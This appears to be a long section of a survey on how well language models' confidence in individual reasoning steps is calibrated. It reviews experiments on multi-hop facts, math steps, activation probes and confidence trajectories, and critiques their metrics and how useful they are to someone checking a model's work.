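Whether a leaf deserves checking depends on how much the root relies on it. Let $r$ be the chance that the root is right if the leaf is right, and $s$ the chance if the leaf is wrong. Overstating confidence in the leaf by some amount overstates confidence in the root by that amount times $r - s$. If the root can't be right unless the leaf is, $s$ is zero and $r - s$ is large. Most wrong years for Kurosawa's date would still come before 1994, so there $r - s$ is small. An overseer who checks the leaves with the lowest confidence first will sometimes spend time on leaves that hardly affect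 the root.

Redundancy has a similar effect. If the root is the majority answer of five independent attempts, each right 80% of the time, at least three are right 94% of the time. With a stated confidence of 0.95 for each attempt, the same calculation gives 99.9%. The expected failure rate is then about one in 860, when the actual rate is about one in 17.

A run can also succeed despite an error if the model repairs it along the way. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* models a run as clean, contaminated by an error, or failed. At each step, a clean run picks up an error with probability 0.03, and a contaminated run fails permanently with probability 0.05. After 50 steps, 43% of runs have avoided failure if errors are never repaired, compared with 83% if a contaminated run has a 30% chance of repair at each step. The product of the per-step probabilities of staying clean, $0.97^{50}$, is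 about 0.22 in both cases. For agents that can correct themselves, this product is better treated as a lower bound on the probability of success than as an estimate of it.

Checking every step doesn't always help, however. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026) gives a formula for a step's reliability after an imperfect check:

$$p' = p(1 - fb) + (1-p)\,cr$$

Here the check catches a wrong step with probability $c$, and the agent then repairs it with probability $r$. The check also flags a right step with probability $f$, and the agent then breaks it with probability $b$. With $c = 0.5$, $r = 0.6$, $f = 0.1$ and $b = 0.2$, steps that were right 80% of the time become right 84% of the time, and the chance that all five are right rises from 0.33 to 0.43. But the same check makes steps that were right 95% of the time slightly worse, because with so few errors the agent breaks more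 right steps than it repairs wrong ones. An overseer with calibrated step confidences could apply the check only to the doubtful steps. The overconfident model above gives every leaf a confidence of 0.95, so the overseer would skip a check that was worth making.

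## Experiments that check each step against a known answer

In the last section's example, a model gave every leaf a confidence of 0.95 when only 80% were right. To measure the gap between confidence and accuracy in real models, researchers need steps whose correctness they can check without using the final answer. Few studies have such labels, and several of those report discrimination but not calibration.

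### Facts behind multi-hop answers

The most complete calibration results come from Ishii and colleagues. They gave four models 1,000 two- or three-hop questions from JEMHopQA, a Japanese dataset. The models had to write their evidence as triplets of subject, relation and object, such as (Akira Kurosawa, year of first Academy Award, 1951), and then give the answer. The prompts contained worked examples but no source documents, so the models had to recall facts from memory. GPT-4.1 then matched each triplet against the dataset's gold evidence, so the labels measure local correctness.

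The table gives the ECE of the triplet confidences before and after temperature scaling, a correction explained below. Token probabilities were unavailable for two of the models.

| Signal | GPT-4.1-nano | GPT-4.1-mini | Llama-4-Maverick | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling agreement | 0.096 → 0.128 | 0.172 → 0.139 | 0.190 → 0.145 | 0.107 → 0.188 |
| Token probability | 0.140 → 0.065 | 0.095 → 0.072 | – | – |
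| Verbalized number | 0.322 → 0.109 | 0.297 → 0.125 | 0.316 → 0.137 | 0.508 → 0.326 |
| Verbalized number, after written reasoning | 0.346 → 0.114 | 0.305 → 0.140 | 0.295 → 0.086 | 0.500 → 0.297 |
| Verbalized phrase | 0.294 → 0.049 | 0.288 → 0.054 | 0.297 → 0.079 | 0.491 → 0.124 |
| One verbalized number for the whole chain | 0.313 → 0.044 | 0.295 → 0.064 | 0.285 → 0.093 | 0.516 → 0.337 |

Before scaling, verbalized confidence had an ECE of roughly 0.3 for three models and 0.508 for the fourth, Phi-4. Phi-4 got 46% of its triplets right when it stated a confidence for each. A model with that accuracy that always stated 1.00 would have an ECE of 0.54, so Phi-4 was badly overconfident and stated something close to 1.00 nearly every time. Sampling agreement for the same model and questions had an ECE of only 0.107, so Phi-4's repeated attempts varied enough to give a usable warning of errors.

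The two better signals rank differently depending on the model and dataset. Token probability had the lower ECE for GPT-4.1-mini, while sampling agreement had the lower ECE for the smaller GPT-4.1-nano. On 300 English questions from another dataset, 2WikiMultiHopQA, the order reversed for GPT-4.1-mini, with an ECE of 0.232 for token probability and 0.163 for sampling agreement. Sampling agreement had the lowest raw ECE for all three models tested in English, at 0.108 to 0.163. That makes it the safer choice for someone who can't test both, although it requires generating ten solutions per question.

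Calibration also depends on when the model states its confidence. In a preliminary test on 120 questions, Ishii and colleagues asked for confidence scores either alongside the triplets or in a separate message afterwards. Triplet ECE after scaling was 0.101 when the model gave the scores alongside the triplets and 0.246 when it gave them afterwards.

### What temperature scaling repairs

Temperature scaling replaces each confidence $p$ with

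$$p' = \sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{T}\ln\frac{p}{1-p}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns log-odds back into a probability. A temperature $T$ above 1 pulls every confidence toward 0.5. With $T = 4$, for example, 0.95 becomes 0.68. Ishii and colleagues chose the $T$ that minimized ECE on four fifths of the data and measured the result on the remaining fifth, rotating through all five parts.

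This nearly reverses the ranking for GPT-4.1-mini. Verbalized phrases now do best (0.054), followed by the single number for the whole chain (0.064) and token probability (0.072). Sampling agreement is close to last (0.139).

The Brier scores lead to a different conclusion. After scaling, they are 0.186 for token probability, 0.197 for sampling agreement, 0.225 for whole-chain numbers and 0.227 for phrases. Giving every triplet the same confidence, equal to the share of triplets that were right, would score about 0.23 to 0.24. Phrases and whole-chain numbers are barely better than that because scaling has moved their values toward the overall accuracy, which makes them much like the constant rule in the first section.

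Some of the scaled figures are also odd. Scaling raised the ECE of Phi-4's sampling agreement from 0.107 to 0.188, although $T = 1$ would have left it unchanged. The Brier score rose too, so the way ECE groups predictions isn't the cause. The ECE of Phi-4's verbalized numbers fell only to 0.326, although a very large $T$ would have pushed nearly all of them to 0.5 and lowered the ECE to about 0.04. Perhaps the search for $T$ covered too narrow a range, or handled confidences of exactly 1 badly. The scaled figures therefore look less trustworthy than the raw ones.

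### Are steps better calibrated than answers?

The same experiments give calibration for final answers, so one can compare the two for a fixed model and signal.

| Model | Signal | Triplet ECE | Answer ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | Sampling agreement | 0.172 | 0.17 |
| Phi-4 | Sampling agreement | 0.107 | 0.16 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Verbalized number | 0.297 | 0.266 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | Verbalized number | 0.316 | 0.240 |
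| Phi-4 | Verbalized number | 0.508 | 0.426 |

Calibration was not consistently better on either triplets or answers. Sampling agreement was about as well calibrated on triplets as on answers for one model and better calibrated on triplets for the other. Verbalized confidence was less well calibrated on triplets for all three models.

In the verbalized results, the models apparently stated about the same confidence for triplets as for answers, and the answers came out better calibrated because more of them were right. If a model is overconfident throughout, its mean confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. For GPT-4.1-mini, that sum is 0.93 for triplets and 0.92 for answers. For Maverick it is 0.92 and 0.90, and for Phi-4 it is 0.97 for both. On a task where the steps were easier than the final question, the same uniform confidence would make the steps look better calibrated.

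Ishii and colleagues also found that models' confidence in their answers was better calibrated when they wrote out evidence. GPT-4.1-mini's verbalized answer ECE was 0.363 when it gave only an answer, 0.280 when it also wrote triplets, and 0.266 when it rated the triplets too. Ishii and colleagues suggest that assessing evidence makes models assess themselves more realistically. By the same arithmetic, most of the gain seems to have come from accuracy, which rose from 53% to 65% once the model wrote triplets, while its stated confidence didn't fall. Maverick is the exception among the three models. Rating its triplets lowered its mean answer confidence from about 0.98 to 0.90 with no change in accuracy, and its ECE fell from 0.326 to 0.240.

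### Do finer units help?

Ishii and colleagues also conclude that confidence in single triplets is better calibrated than confidence in a whole reasoning chain. But their comparison also changes how confidence is measured. The chain's confidence is a verbalized number, while the best triplet results come from token probability or sampling agreement.

The advantage disappears when the signal is held fixed, so the gain in raw calibration came largely from changing the signal. GPT-4.1-mini's ECE was 0.295 with one stated number per chain and 0.297 with one per triplet. The chain had the lower ECE in four of the seven combinations of model and dataset, and the triplets had the lower ECE in the other three.

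Finer units do help find errors, though. Some answers are right although part of the evidence is wrong, as with the date for Kurosawa. An earlier manual study by the same researchers found this in 31% of cases on JEMHopQA. To detect such answers automatically, they scored each solution by its lowest triplet confidence. With sampling agreement, this gave an AUROC of 0.74 for GPT-4.1-mini, 0.69 for Maverick and 0.84 for Phi-4, compared with 0.59, 0.53 and 0.65 for confidence in the final answer.

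This advantage remains when every confidence is verbalized. Triplet confidence then outperforms whole-chain confidence in all seven combinations, by 0.09 to 0.18. It also outperforms answer confidence in all seven, though only by 0.01 for Phi-4. Asking for a confidence in each fact therefore seems worthwhile even if the numbers are no better calibrated, since they give an overseer some idea of which facts to check.

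GPT-4.1-mini's token probabilities had the lowest raw ECE of its six signals, but they were close to chance at detecting right answers based on wrong evidence (AUROC 0.54). This is puzzling, because the same signal was the best of the six at ranking individual triplets. Detection from token probabilities was also near chance for GPT-4.1-nano (0.52) and for GPT-4.1 on the English questions (0.51), so the result is probably not specific to one model.

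### The facts that models get confidently wrong

Ishii and colleagues read 90 wrong triplets, 30 from each of three models, that had appeared in all ten sampled solutions and so had a confidence of 1.0. Nearly half (49%) had a number close to the correct one, such as 1873 for 1871 or 12 cities for 14. Another 38% confused one entity with another that had a similar name or belonged to the same category. In 10%, the model had copied something from the question into its evidence. For example, it would assign the azalea to one of two cities when asked which of them has it as its flower. Most of the rest were default values, such as assuming that a company's financial year ends on March 31.

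Drawing more samples won't expose these errors, because the model makes the same mistake every time. An overseer who relies on agreement between samples would benefit from spot-checking years, counts and similar names even when all the samples agree.

The team also read 90 correct triplets with low confidence. In 27% of them, the model's samples were split between plausible alternatives. For example, its answers for the pianist Don Shirley's birthplace were divided almost evenly among the United States, which is correct, Berlin and New York City. Relations that combine several facts made up 22%, and precise dates and large numbers made up 21%. Much of this low confidence looks reasonable rather than miscalibrated. The model usually gave exact calendar dates lower confidence, but it was often overconfident about bare years and small counts, which are easier to get nearly right.

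Researchers have also studied calibration for "atomic" claims, the single factual statements in a long free-text answer. Ishii and colleagues chose triplets instead because free-text claims are hard to match to gold evidence one by one.

### Scoring each step or the whole response

In *Self-Evaluating LLMs for Multi-Step Tasks*, Mavi, Jaroria and Sun (2025) tested whether scoring each step catches flawed responses better than giving the whole response one score. They fine-tuned a Llama model with 11 billion parameters on two tasks. In GSM8K, the model solved word problems in about five steps and sent each formula to a calculator. CoQA consists of conversations about a passage, with an average of 13.5 questions each, many of which depend on earlier ones. GPT-5 labeled each step by comparing it with the reference. The researchers reviewed 100 samples per dataset and found GPT-5 more than 96%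 accurate.

In the step-level version, each step gets a score, and the worst score determines whether the response is flagged. The table gives AUROC for six methods. Self-certainty measures how far the model's token probabilities are from uniform, and the activation probe is a small classifier that takes the model's internal state as input.

| Method | GSM8K, whole | GSM8K, by step | CoQA, whole | CoQA, by step |
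|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama fine-tuned as a scorer | 0.843 | **0.907** | 0.689 | **0.952** |
| Activation probe | 0.608 | 0.750 | 0.792 | 0.919 |
| Llama prompted as a judge | 0.586 | 0.676 | 0.522 | 0.613 |
| GPT-4.1-mini prompted as a judge | 0.880 | 0.670 | 0.548 | 0.665 |
| Self-certainty | 0.649 | 0.395 | 0.523 | 0.849 |
| Verbalized confidence | 0.556 | 0.546 | 0.502 | 0.624 |

On CoQA, step scoring outperforms a single overall score for every method. The conversations are long, and a single score covers a dozen answers on different points. The model answered 81.2% of questions correctly but got only 16.1% of conversations entirely right. If errors were independent, it would have got about 6% of average-length conversations entirely right. Variation in length explains part of the difference, but the figures also fit the positive dependence described in the theory section.

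On GSM8K, scoring each step does worse than scoring the whole solution for three of the six methods. GPT-4.1-mini drops from 0.880 to 0.670. One plausible reason is that a judge given the complete solution can solve the problem itself and compare results, which is harder with only part of the solution. Taking the worst of five noisy scores also means that one mistakenly low score can make a good solution look wrong. Self-certainty drops below chance, which Mavi and colleagues attribute to the calculator's outputs distorting the token probabilities.

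They also looked at the 60 of 879 GSM8K solutions that reached the right answer through wrong steps. In one, the model assumed that two people were 5 and 15 years old, which the problem never said, but the answer was still right because only the sum of their ages mattered. The fine-tuned scorer caught 60% of these cases when it scored each step and 37% when it scored the whole response. GPT-4.1-mini again did better with the whole response, catching 50% compared with 30% by step. With only 60 solutions, modest differences between methods mean little.

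These results measure discrimination, not calibration. Mavi and colleagues report ECE on GSM8K, but they measure it against the final answer. The fine-tuned scorer's ECE was 0.075 when it scored the whole response and 0.144 when the worst step determined the score. The worst-step version ranked responses slightly better but was worse calibrated.

During training, each scorer received the corrected history before scoring the next step, so it learned the conditional probability that the chain rule multiplies. In use, however, it received the model's own history, including any mistakes, and the step scores were combined by taking the worst one instead of their product.

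### Mathematics steps and self-evaluation

Many papers that report calibration for mathematics steps don't have step labels. For example, *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) reports an ECE that grows with depth, but scores every step against the final answer.

In *Diagnosing Multi-step Reasoning Failures in Black-box LLMs via Stepwise Confidence Attribution*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) sampled solutions from three open models on GSM8K, MATH and MoreHopQA, a multi-hop question set. GPT-4o then labeled each step right or wrong after seeing the problem and its correct answer. The ranges below cover all nine combinations of model and dataset.

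| Signal | Step ECE | Step AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Self-evaluation, P(True) | 0.46–0.74 | 0.40–0.53 |
| Token likelihood | 0.12–0.33 | 0.25–0.51 |
| Token entropy | 0.05–0.29 | 0.41–0.61 |
| GIBS, a trained consensus method | 0.18–0.41 | 0.58–0.81 |

The self-evaluation ECEs are almost certainly high because the models' confidence was far too low, not too high. With Phi-4-reasoning on MATH, the ECE was 0.742. The ranking of steps by confidence was close to chance, and the most confident 80% of steps were right 75.5% of the time, so overall accuracy must have been about 75%. At that accuracy, a model that was always certain would have an ECE of about 0.25. To reach 0.74, Phi-4-reasoning must have given nearly every step a confidence close to zero. In all nine combinations, the ECE is within about 0.02 of the accuracy on the most confident 80% of steps. It would be strange for models to judge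 all their steps wrong. More likely, they put little probability on the exact word that the researchers scored, and the numbers reflect the prompt format.

The near-chance AUROC is harder to dismiss, because another study found the same thing. *ReProbe* (Ni, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2025) tested how well various signals pick out wrong steps by the open model Qwen3-8B. It used PR-AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve, where a random score gets roughly the share of steps that are wrong. On MATH, P(True) got 0.164 and random scoring got 0.173. P(True) did somewhat better on science questions, where it got 0.263 and random scoring got 0.125. Without examples or training, self-evaluation seems to carry very little information about which mathematics steps are wrong, at least for open models of this size.

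Token likelihood did worse than chance in eight of Liu and colleagues' nine combinations, so wrong steps tended to have *higher* probability than right ones. Ishii and colleagues found token probability useful for ranking triplets, and Ni and colleagues found it slightly better than random on MATH. Length may be part of the reason for the difference. A triplet is a few words long, while Liu and colleagues' steps include a description of the operation, so the average token probability mostly reflects the wording. That could weaken the signal, but it doesn't explain why wrong steps scored higher than right ones.

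GIBS learns from sampled solutions that reached the right answer. It gives a step high confidence if similar steps, connected in similar ways, recur across those solutions, and it needs no answer key once trained. It had the best AUROC in seven of the nine combinations, but not the best calibration. With Phi-4-reasoning on MATH, GIBS had an AUROC of 0.69 and an ECE of 0.41, while an average of text similarity had an AUROC of 0.61 and an ECE of 0.10. On PRM800K, a set of GPT-4 solutions with human labels on every step, GIBS reached an AUROC of 0.66, and an untrained variant that compares steps by textual entailment reached 0.82.

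Late errors may inflate scores on all such tests, because a solution that has already gone wrong looks unlike any correct one, which makes its later errors easy to spot. Liu and colleagues checked this on MoreHopQA by dropping every wrong step after the first. GIBS's AUROC fell slightly for two models (from 0.65 to 0.62 and from 0.81 to 0.79) and rose slightly for the third.

### Judging steps written by another model

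Verbalized confidence was much better calibrated in a study where models judged steps they had not written. *ConfProBench* (Zhou, Chang and Wu, 2025) tested 14 vision-language models on 1,200 science and mathematics problems with solutions written by other models. Each judge stated the probability that a step was correct, and the step labels came from an existing annotated benchmark. GPT-4o had an ECE of 0.019 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.043, but MiniCPM-V, a small open model, had 0.45.

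GPT-4o's ECE of 0.019 is far below anything in the JEMHopQA table, but the tasks differ in ways that favor the judge. GPT-4o received the problem's final answer along with the solution. It also hadn't written the steps it judged, whereas a model that has just written a false date is likely to rate it as plausible for the same reason it wrote it. The ECE also measures confidence in the judge's verdict. A judge that gives a step a 0.1 chance of being correct counts as 0.9 confident that the step is wrong, so the figure isn't directly comparable with an ECE computed from confidence in the steps themselves.

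Zhou and colleagues also report that calibration is far worse on incorrect steps, with an ECE of 0.77 for GPT-4o against 0.11 on correct ones. This is probably an artifact. For all 14 judges, the two numbers add up to between 0.87 and 1.01, as one would expect if the steps were split by whether the judge's verdict was right rather than whether the step was. Accuracy would then be 1 in one group and 0 in the other by construction, and even a perfectly calibrated judge would show the same pattern. The overall ECE doesn't have this problem.

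The models' stated confidence was also sensitive to irrelevant changes. When the researchers swapped in synonyms, rearranged sentences or altered images without changing the meaning, GPT-4o's confidence changed by more than 0.01 on 22% of steps, and the average change on those steps was 0.13. For InternVL3-38B, an open model, confidence changed on 62% of steps.

### Probes of internal activations

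A probe is a small classifier that predicts something about a model's output from the model's internal activations. If the activations carry information about errors that the model's stated confidence leaves out, a probe trained on step labels might recover that information.

In *Deep Hidden Cognition Facilitates Reliable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Chen, Hu and Hong (2026) built examples consisting of a question, the reasoning so far, and a next step that was either true or false. In one example, the question is whether coral is an animal, and the next step is either that coral polyps catch plankton with their tentacles (true) or that they photosynthesize (false). The researchers trained a separate probe on each attention head, one of the many parallel units in a model's layers that combine information from earlier words. The best probes told true steps from false ones with up to 85% accuracy.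 This figure is probably somewhat inflated by the selection effect that Smith and Winkler describe, because it is the highest score among many heads on one validation set. Chen and colleagues then combined the best heads into a confidence predictor with an ECE of 0.02 to 0.04, but they measured this on final answers to ordinary questions, so it is not direct evidence of the predictor's calibration on steps.

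Ni and colleagues trained their probes on about 32,000 solutions to mathematics problems and tested them on individual steps. The training labels came either from DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model, or from the model under study, which graded its own steps with the correct answer provided. DeepSeek-R1 also supplied the test labels, and it agreed with human annotators on 95% of PRM800K steps and about 90% of steps elsewhere. The table gives PR-AUC for finding wrong steps by Qwen3-8B.

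| Method | MATH | GSM8K | StrategyQA | Average over eight datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.173 | 0.061 | 0.116 | 0.278 |
| P(True) | 0.164 | 0.059 | 0.126 | 0.302 |
| Highest-scoring untrained signal on average | 0.221 | 0.106 | 0.114 | 0.326 |
| Probe on hidden states, self-labeled | 0.558 | 0.673 | 0.381 | 0.604 |
| Process reward model with 7 billion parameters | 0.531 | 0.702 | 0.334 | 0.565 |

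The probe has fewer than 10 million parameters but matches a process reward model hundreds of times larger, and it transfers from mathematics to question answering. It clearly beats every untrained signal. Surprisingly, labels from the model itself worked slightly better on average than those from DeepSeek-R1 (0.604 against 0.582), which is useful when no stronger model is available to do the labeling.

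These are again ranking results, and the training method gives a reason to doubt that the probe's raw outputs are calibrated. Ni and colleagues gave wrong steps extra weight in training because they are rare. If the weights fully balance the two classes, the probe would assign a 50% chance of being wrong to a step with the average 17% chance on MATH. This would make the probe underconfident, and its outputs would need correcting before anyone multiplied them. Park and colleagues found the opposite error in process reward models, whose scores are consistently too high when read as success probabilities.

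Information about correctness can also be present before the model writes its answer. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025), probes on a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 used earlier paragraphs in a stretch of reasoning to predict whether the intermediate answer at its end would be correct. The predictions improved as the paragraphs got closer to that answer.

It is unclear how much of this comes from hidden knowledge, since a probe may pick up information that is also visible in the text. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, compared a probe with a classifier that used eleven features of the text, such as how often the model backtracked. Both predicted whether the final answer would be correct. On solutions by Qwen3-8B, the probe's AUROC was 0.81 and the text classifier's was 0.77. The probes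 trained on true step labels might beat a text classifier by more, but confirming that would require the same comparison.

The probe was well calibrated overall, but it gave a confidence of at least 0.5 to 81% of the failed solutions in which a single step had ruined an otherwise recoverable attempt. Its average calibration could still be good because only a minority of solutions failed. Subhnil and colleagues used rollouts to find the ruinous step, which they took to be the point after which almost no continuation succeeded, so it was not necessarily the first wrong step. For the 4-billion-parameter version of the model, they trained another probe specifically to predict that step. In ten runs, this second probe never beat a rule that guessed a late step from the length of the solution alone.

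## Studies of confidence along a reasoning trace without step labels

Step labels are expensive, so many researchers use only an answer key. They record the model's confidence at each point in a written chain of reasoning and score each value against whether the final answer is correct.

Such scores can give early warning of failure but can't show whether a particular step was right, because every step is counted as right or wrong according to whether the whole trace succeeded. Even a sound step counts as wrong if the trace failed.

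The mismatch can be large. Suppose a model gives every step a confidence of 0.95, each step is right 95% of the time, independently of the others, and the answer is right only if all the steps are. The model is then perfectly calibrated against step labels. But ten-step solutions succeed only 60% of the time, so the same confidences have an ECE of 0.35 when measured against the final answer. For twenty-step solutions, the ECE is 0.59. Measured this way, the model looks overconfident, and more so on longer problems.

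### Token probability at each step

In *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability*, Xinghao Zhao reports that calibration gets worse along the trace. Zhao had Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, solve 300 GSM8K problems and computed a confidence for each step from its token probabilities. ECE rose from 0.186 at the first step to 0.312 at the eighth.

ECE probably rose because problems that need long solutions are harder, and the model's confidence had little to do with it. Zhao took the average log-probability of the tokens in a step, added 1.5 and applied the logistic function. An average log-probability can't exceed zero, so this confidence can't exceed 0.818, and at the first step all 300 values fell between 0.802 and 0.818. When confidence is nearly constant, ECE is the distance between that constant and the accuracy. Across all 300 chains, accuracy was 63%. The last ECE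 figure, 0.312, includes only chains with at least eight steps, and it implies that about half of those were right.

The choice of formula even determines whether the confidences are too high or too low. Without the added 1.5, the first-step confidences run from 0.475 to 0.500, which is too low, and the ECE is 0.133. If token probabilities stay about the same at later steps, as Zhao's comments suggest, this version would be almost perfectly calibrated at the eighth step, and the same data would show calibration improving with depth.

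Zhao acknowledges that final correctness, the only available target, is a mismatch for early steps. A trend test over the eight positions was not significant (rank correlation 0.27, p = 0.45), which Zhao attributes to the small number of points. But the published ECE values never fall from one step to the next, so the correlation should be close to 1. The eighth-step value is also based on very few chains, 42 according to one table and 25 according to another.

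### Whether the answer settles down

Zhao's other measurement is more useful. After each step, Zhao sampled five short completions and computed the entropy of their final answers:

$$H_k = -\sum_a p_k(a)\,\ln p_k(a)$$

Here $p_k(a)$ is the share of completions after step $k$ that end in answer $a$. Five matching answers give an entropy of 0, a four-to-one split gives 0.50, and a three-to-two split gives 0.67. Zhao calls a chain monotone if its entropy never rises by more than 0.01 from one step to the next. Monotone chains were right more often than other chains in every run.

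| Run | Problems | Share monotone | Accuracy, monotone | Accuracy, other chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K sample | 300 | 74% | 68.8% | 46.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, all of GSM8K | 1,319 | 68% | 93.2% | 81.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 500 | 27% | 63.7% | 30.4% |
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K sample | 300 | 40% | 72.3% | 37.6% |

On MATH-500, accuracy also fell with the number of entropy rises, from 43.4% with one rise to 24.2% with two and 9.7% with three or more. The total drop in entropy from first step to last barely correlated with correctness (rank correlation −0.06 on the first sample). Zhao attributes this to some chains converging quickly on a wrong answer. Another likely reason is that when a chain's five answers agree from the start, its entropy cannot fall, even though the chain counts as monotone and the problem is probably easy.

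Difficulty explains some of the accuracy gap, but apparently not all of it. Zhao also sampled three complete solutions per problem and grouped the problems by how many agreed. Within each group, monotone chains were still 18 to 24 percentage points more accurate than non-monotone ones.

The 22-point gap in the first sample probably overestimates the gap on GSM8K. Three reruns with different random seeds gave gaps of 5 to 14 points, and the full test set gave 11.5. The first run must have differed in more than its choice of problems, because the same model got 63% right in that run and about 90% on the full set. This also affects the ECE result, since at 90% accuracy, confidences near 0.81 would be too low instead of too high.

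The entropy signal works reasonably well as an early warning. Chains with no rise in the first two changes in entropy were right 65.7% of the time, compared with 49.0% for the others. The signal works less well for choosing which answers to keep. Keeping only the monotone chains, whose entropy never rose, raised accuracy from 63.0% to 68.8%. Keeping the same number of problems, but choosing those where three complete solutions agreed most, gave 70.6% accuracy and used about 830 tokens per problem, compared with 1,500 for the entropy method.

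*Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) describes a related test that uses fewer samples. The test cuts a finished chain partway, regenerates the rest, and checks whether the same answer comes back. Right answers came back more often than wrong ones. If, for example, 70% of answers are right, and right answers return 90% of the time and wrong ones 60%, then a repeated answer raises the probability of being right from 70% to 78%, while a changed answer lowers it to 37%, making the change much stronger evidence than the repeat.

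### Reading the shape of the sequence

On multiple-choice questions, a researcher can track the model's preferred answer without sampling. Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *STEP*, cut each chain after every line, added the words "Final Answer:" and read off the probabilities of the option letters. They averaged the probability of the option the model eventually chose, giving later steps more weight. Across two open models and four datasets, this score predicted whether the answer was right with an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.92. Statistics computed over all the tokens of the response reached only 0.48 to 0.59.

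This score can't be computed partway through a trace because it depends on which option the model finally chooses. A variant that uses the gap between the two most likely options at each step doesn't need the final choice, and its AUROC is less than 0.02 lower.

It is also unclear how much the earlier steps contribute. Step $i$ of $T$ gets weight $e^{\beta i/T}$, and on Llama-3-8B performance improved as $\beta$ grew, then leveled off at around 5 to 10. With $\beta = 10$ and five steps, the last step gets 86% of the weight. A single confidence reading just before the answer might therefore do nearly as well, but Yu and colleagues don't compare against it.

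Other studies also find most of the signal late in the trace. In *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026), windows nearer the end generally separated right from wrong traces better on GSM8K, MATH and the general-knowledge test MMLU. The very end can be misleading, though. *Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories* (2026) compares stretches of text by Gemini and Claude models with the answer options on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The signal appeared in the next-to-last window but reversed in the last, because the text there is closest to whichever option the model is about to give, right or wrong. Yu and colleagues likewise attribute the leveling-off in their results to the last steps, where the model is almost certain of its choice whether or not it is right. A signal this late is of little use to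 an overseer who wants to save time by stopping bad attempts early.

The evidence conflicts on whether confidence grows differently in right and wrong traces. *Inference Time Optimization with Confidence Dynamics* (2026) divides each trace into ten equal parts and averages token confidence in each. Confidence rose more toward the end of correct traces, while in wrong ones it rose less or fell. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) instead tracks the probability a vision-language model gives its eventual answer, relative to the probability before any reasoning. On visual mathematics problems, this relative probability rose at about the same rate whether the answer was right or wrong.

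The first study measures certainty about the next word, and the second measures commitment to an answer. The second result is compatible with the high AUROC in *STEP*, since right answers can start with a higher probability than wrong ones and keep that lead while both probabilities grow equally. But it suggests that growing commitment to an answer is poor evidence that the answer is right.

#### Temporal logic and running averages

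In *Confidence over Time*, Mao, Venkat and colleagues (2026) describe these shapes with signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about how a quantity behaves over time. One such statement is "confidence stays at or above 0.8 from step 1 to step 3". Its robustness is the margin by which it holds or, if negative, fails. If the three confidences are 0.92, 0.71 and 0.95, the lowest is 0.09 below the threshold, so the robustness is −0.09. The statement "confidence reaches 0.8 at some point" has a robustness of +0.15, because the highest confidence is 0.15 above the threshold.

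A search procedure finds statements whose robustness separates right from wrong responses, and a logistic function converts that robustness into a probability. A small network adjusts the thresholds for each question. All training uses final-answer labels.

The patterns typical of wrong responses varied much less across tasks than those typical of right ones. With patterns found on BIG-Bench Hard, a mixed set of difficult reasoning tasks, Qwen3-8B had an ECE of 0.258 on the causal-reasoning questions of CLadder. Using only the patterns typical of wrong responses reduced the ECE to 0.084. Using patterns found on CLadder itself, with thresholds adjusted for each question, reduced it to 0.035.

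The temporal-logic method had low ECE but weak discrimination, with a best AUROC of 0.617 in a test of different numbers of patterns. On BIG-Bench Hard with Qwen3-8B, its ECE was 0.052, compared with 0.197 for plain self-evaluation, but self-evaluation had a slightly better Brier score (0.217 against 0.224). The temporal-logic method also had an advantage on ECE because it learned from labeled answers and self-evaluation did not.

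Mao and Venkat (2026), in *Recurrent Confidence Chain*, use a simpler summary, the method that gave the highest of the three mean confidences for QwQ-32B in the first section. They compute a confidence $q_i$ for each step from the probabilities of tokens that are related to the previous step, then update a running value:

$$p_i = \delta q_i + (1-\delta)\,p_{i-1}$$

The aim is to keep confident later steps from hiding an early doubtful one. A running average does this only at first, because each new step reduces the weight of earlier ones. With $\delta = 0.4$, which is in the range Mao and Venkat found best, the first step contributes about 1% of the final value of a ten-step chain. If the answer depends on every step, a doubtful first step should lower the final confidence as much after ten steps as after two.

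On exam mathematics with Qwen3-8B, the running value had an ECE of 0.036, compared with 0.140 for a plain average of token probabilities. On CLadder with Gemma-3-12B, the running value was barely better (0.110 against 0.113). The plain average's own ECE for Qwen3-8B on CLadder is 0.126 in *Recurrent Confidence Chain* but 0.200 in *Confidence over Time*, so modest differences between these methods deserve little weight.

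### Probes on truncated traces

Cutting a trace short also provides labels for training a probe. In *Thought calibration*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) stopped reasoning models at various points and made them answer immediately. They trained one linear probe on the model's internal activations to predict whether that early answer was correct, and another to predict whether it matched the answer the model would give after its full reasoning. They used both probes to decide when the model could stop thinking.

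The correctness probe was overconfident. Wu and colleagues attribute this to test problems that the model never solves, however long it reasons. The agreement probe was better calibrated, including on new kinds of problems, and needs no answer key. Stopping early cut reasoning length by up to 60% on problems like those in training and up to 20% on other benchmarks, without loss of accuracy.

Wu and colleagues use "calibrated" to mean that they chose stopping thresholds so that the rate of bad stops should stay below a chosen limit. Their guarantee covers that error rate, not whether each predicted probability matches how often the predicted outcome occurs. It assumes that new problems resemble the ones used to set the thresholds.

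One of their traces shows what the agreement probe tracks. The problem is to find the remainder when the 1,994th term of a sequence is divided by 1,000. At step 37 of 48, the probe's output is 0.342. At step 38 the model reaches 63, the right answer, and the output jumps to 0.717. The model then starts to double-check, and the output falls to 0.646 and 0.479 before rising to 0.985 when the model reaches 63 again.

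The step that scored 0.479 contains correct algebra. Its low score reflects the chance that the model will change its answer, so an overseer who used these scores to find errors would flag a correct step. The overseer could also miss errors, because a model that is unlikely to change a wrong answer should get a high score. Consistent with this, the stopping rule tended to cut long traces first, especially those where the model had failed to solve the problem.

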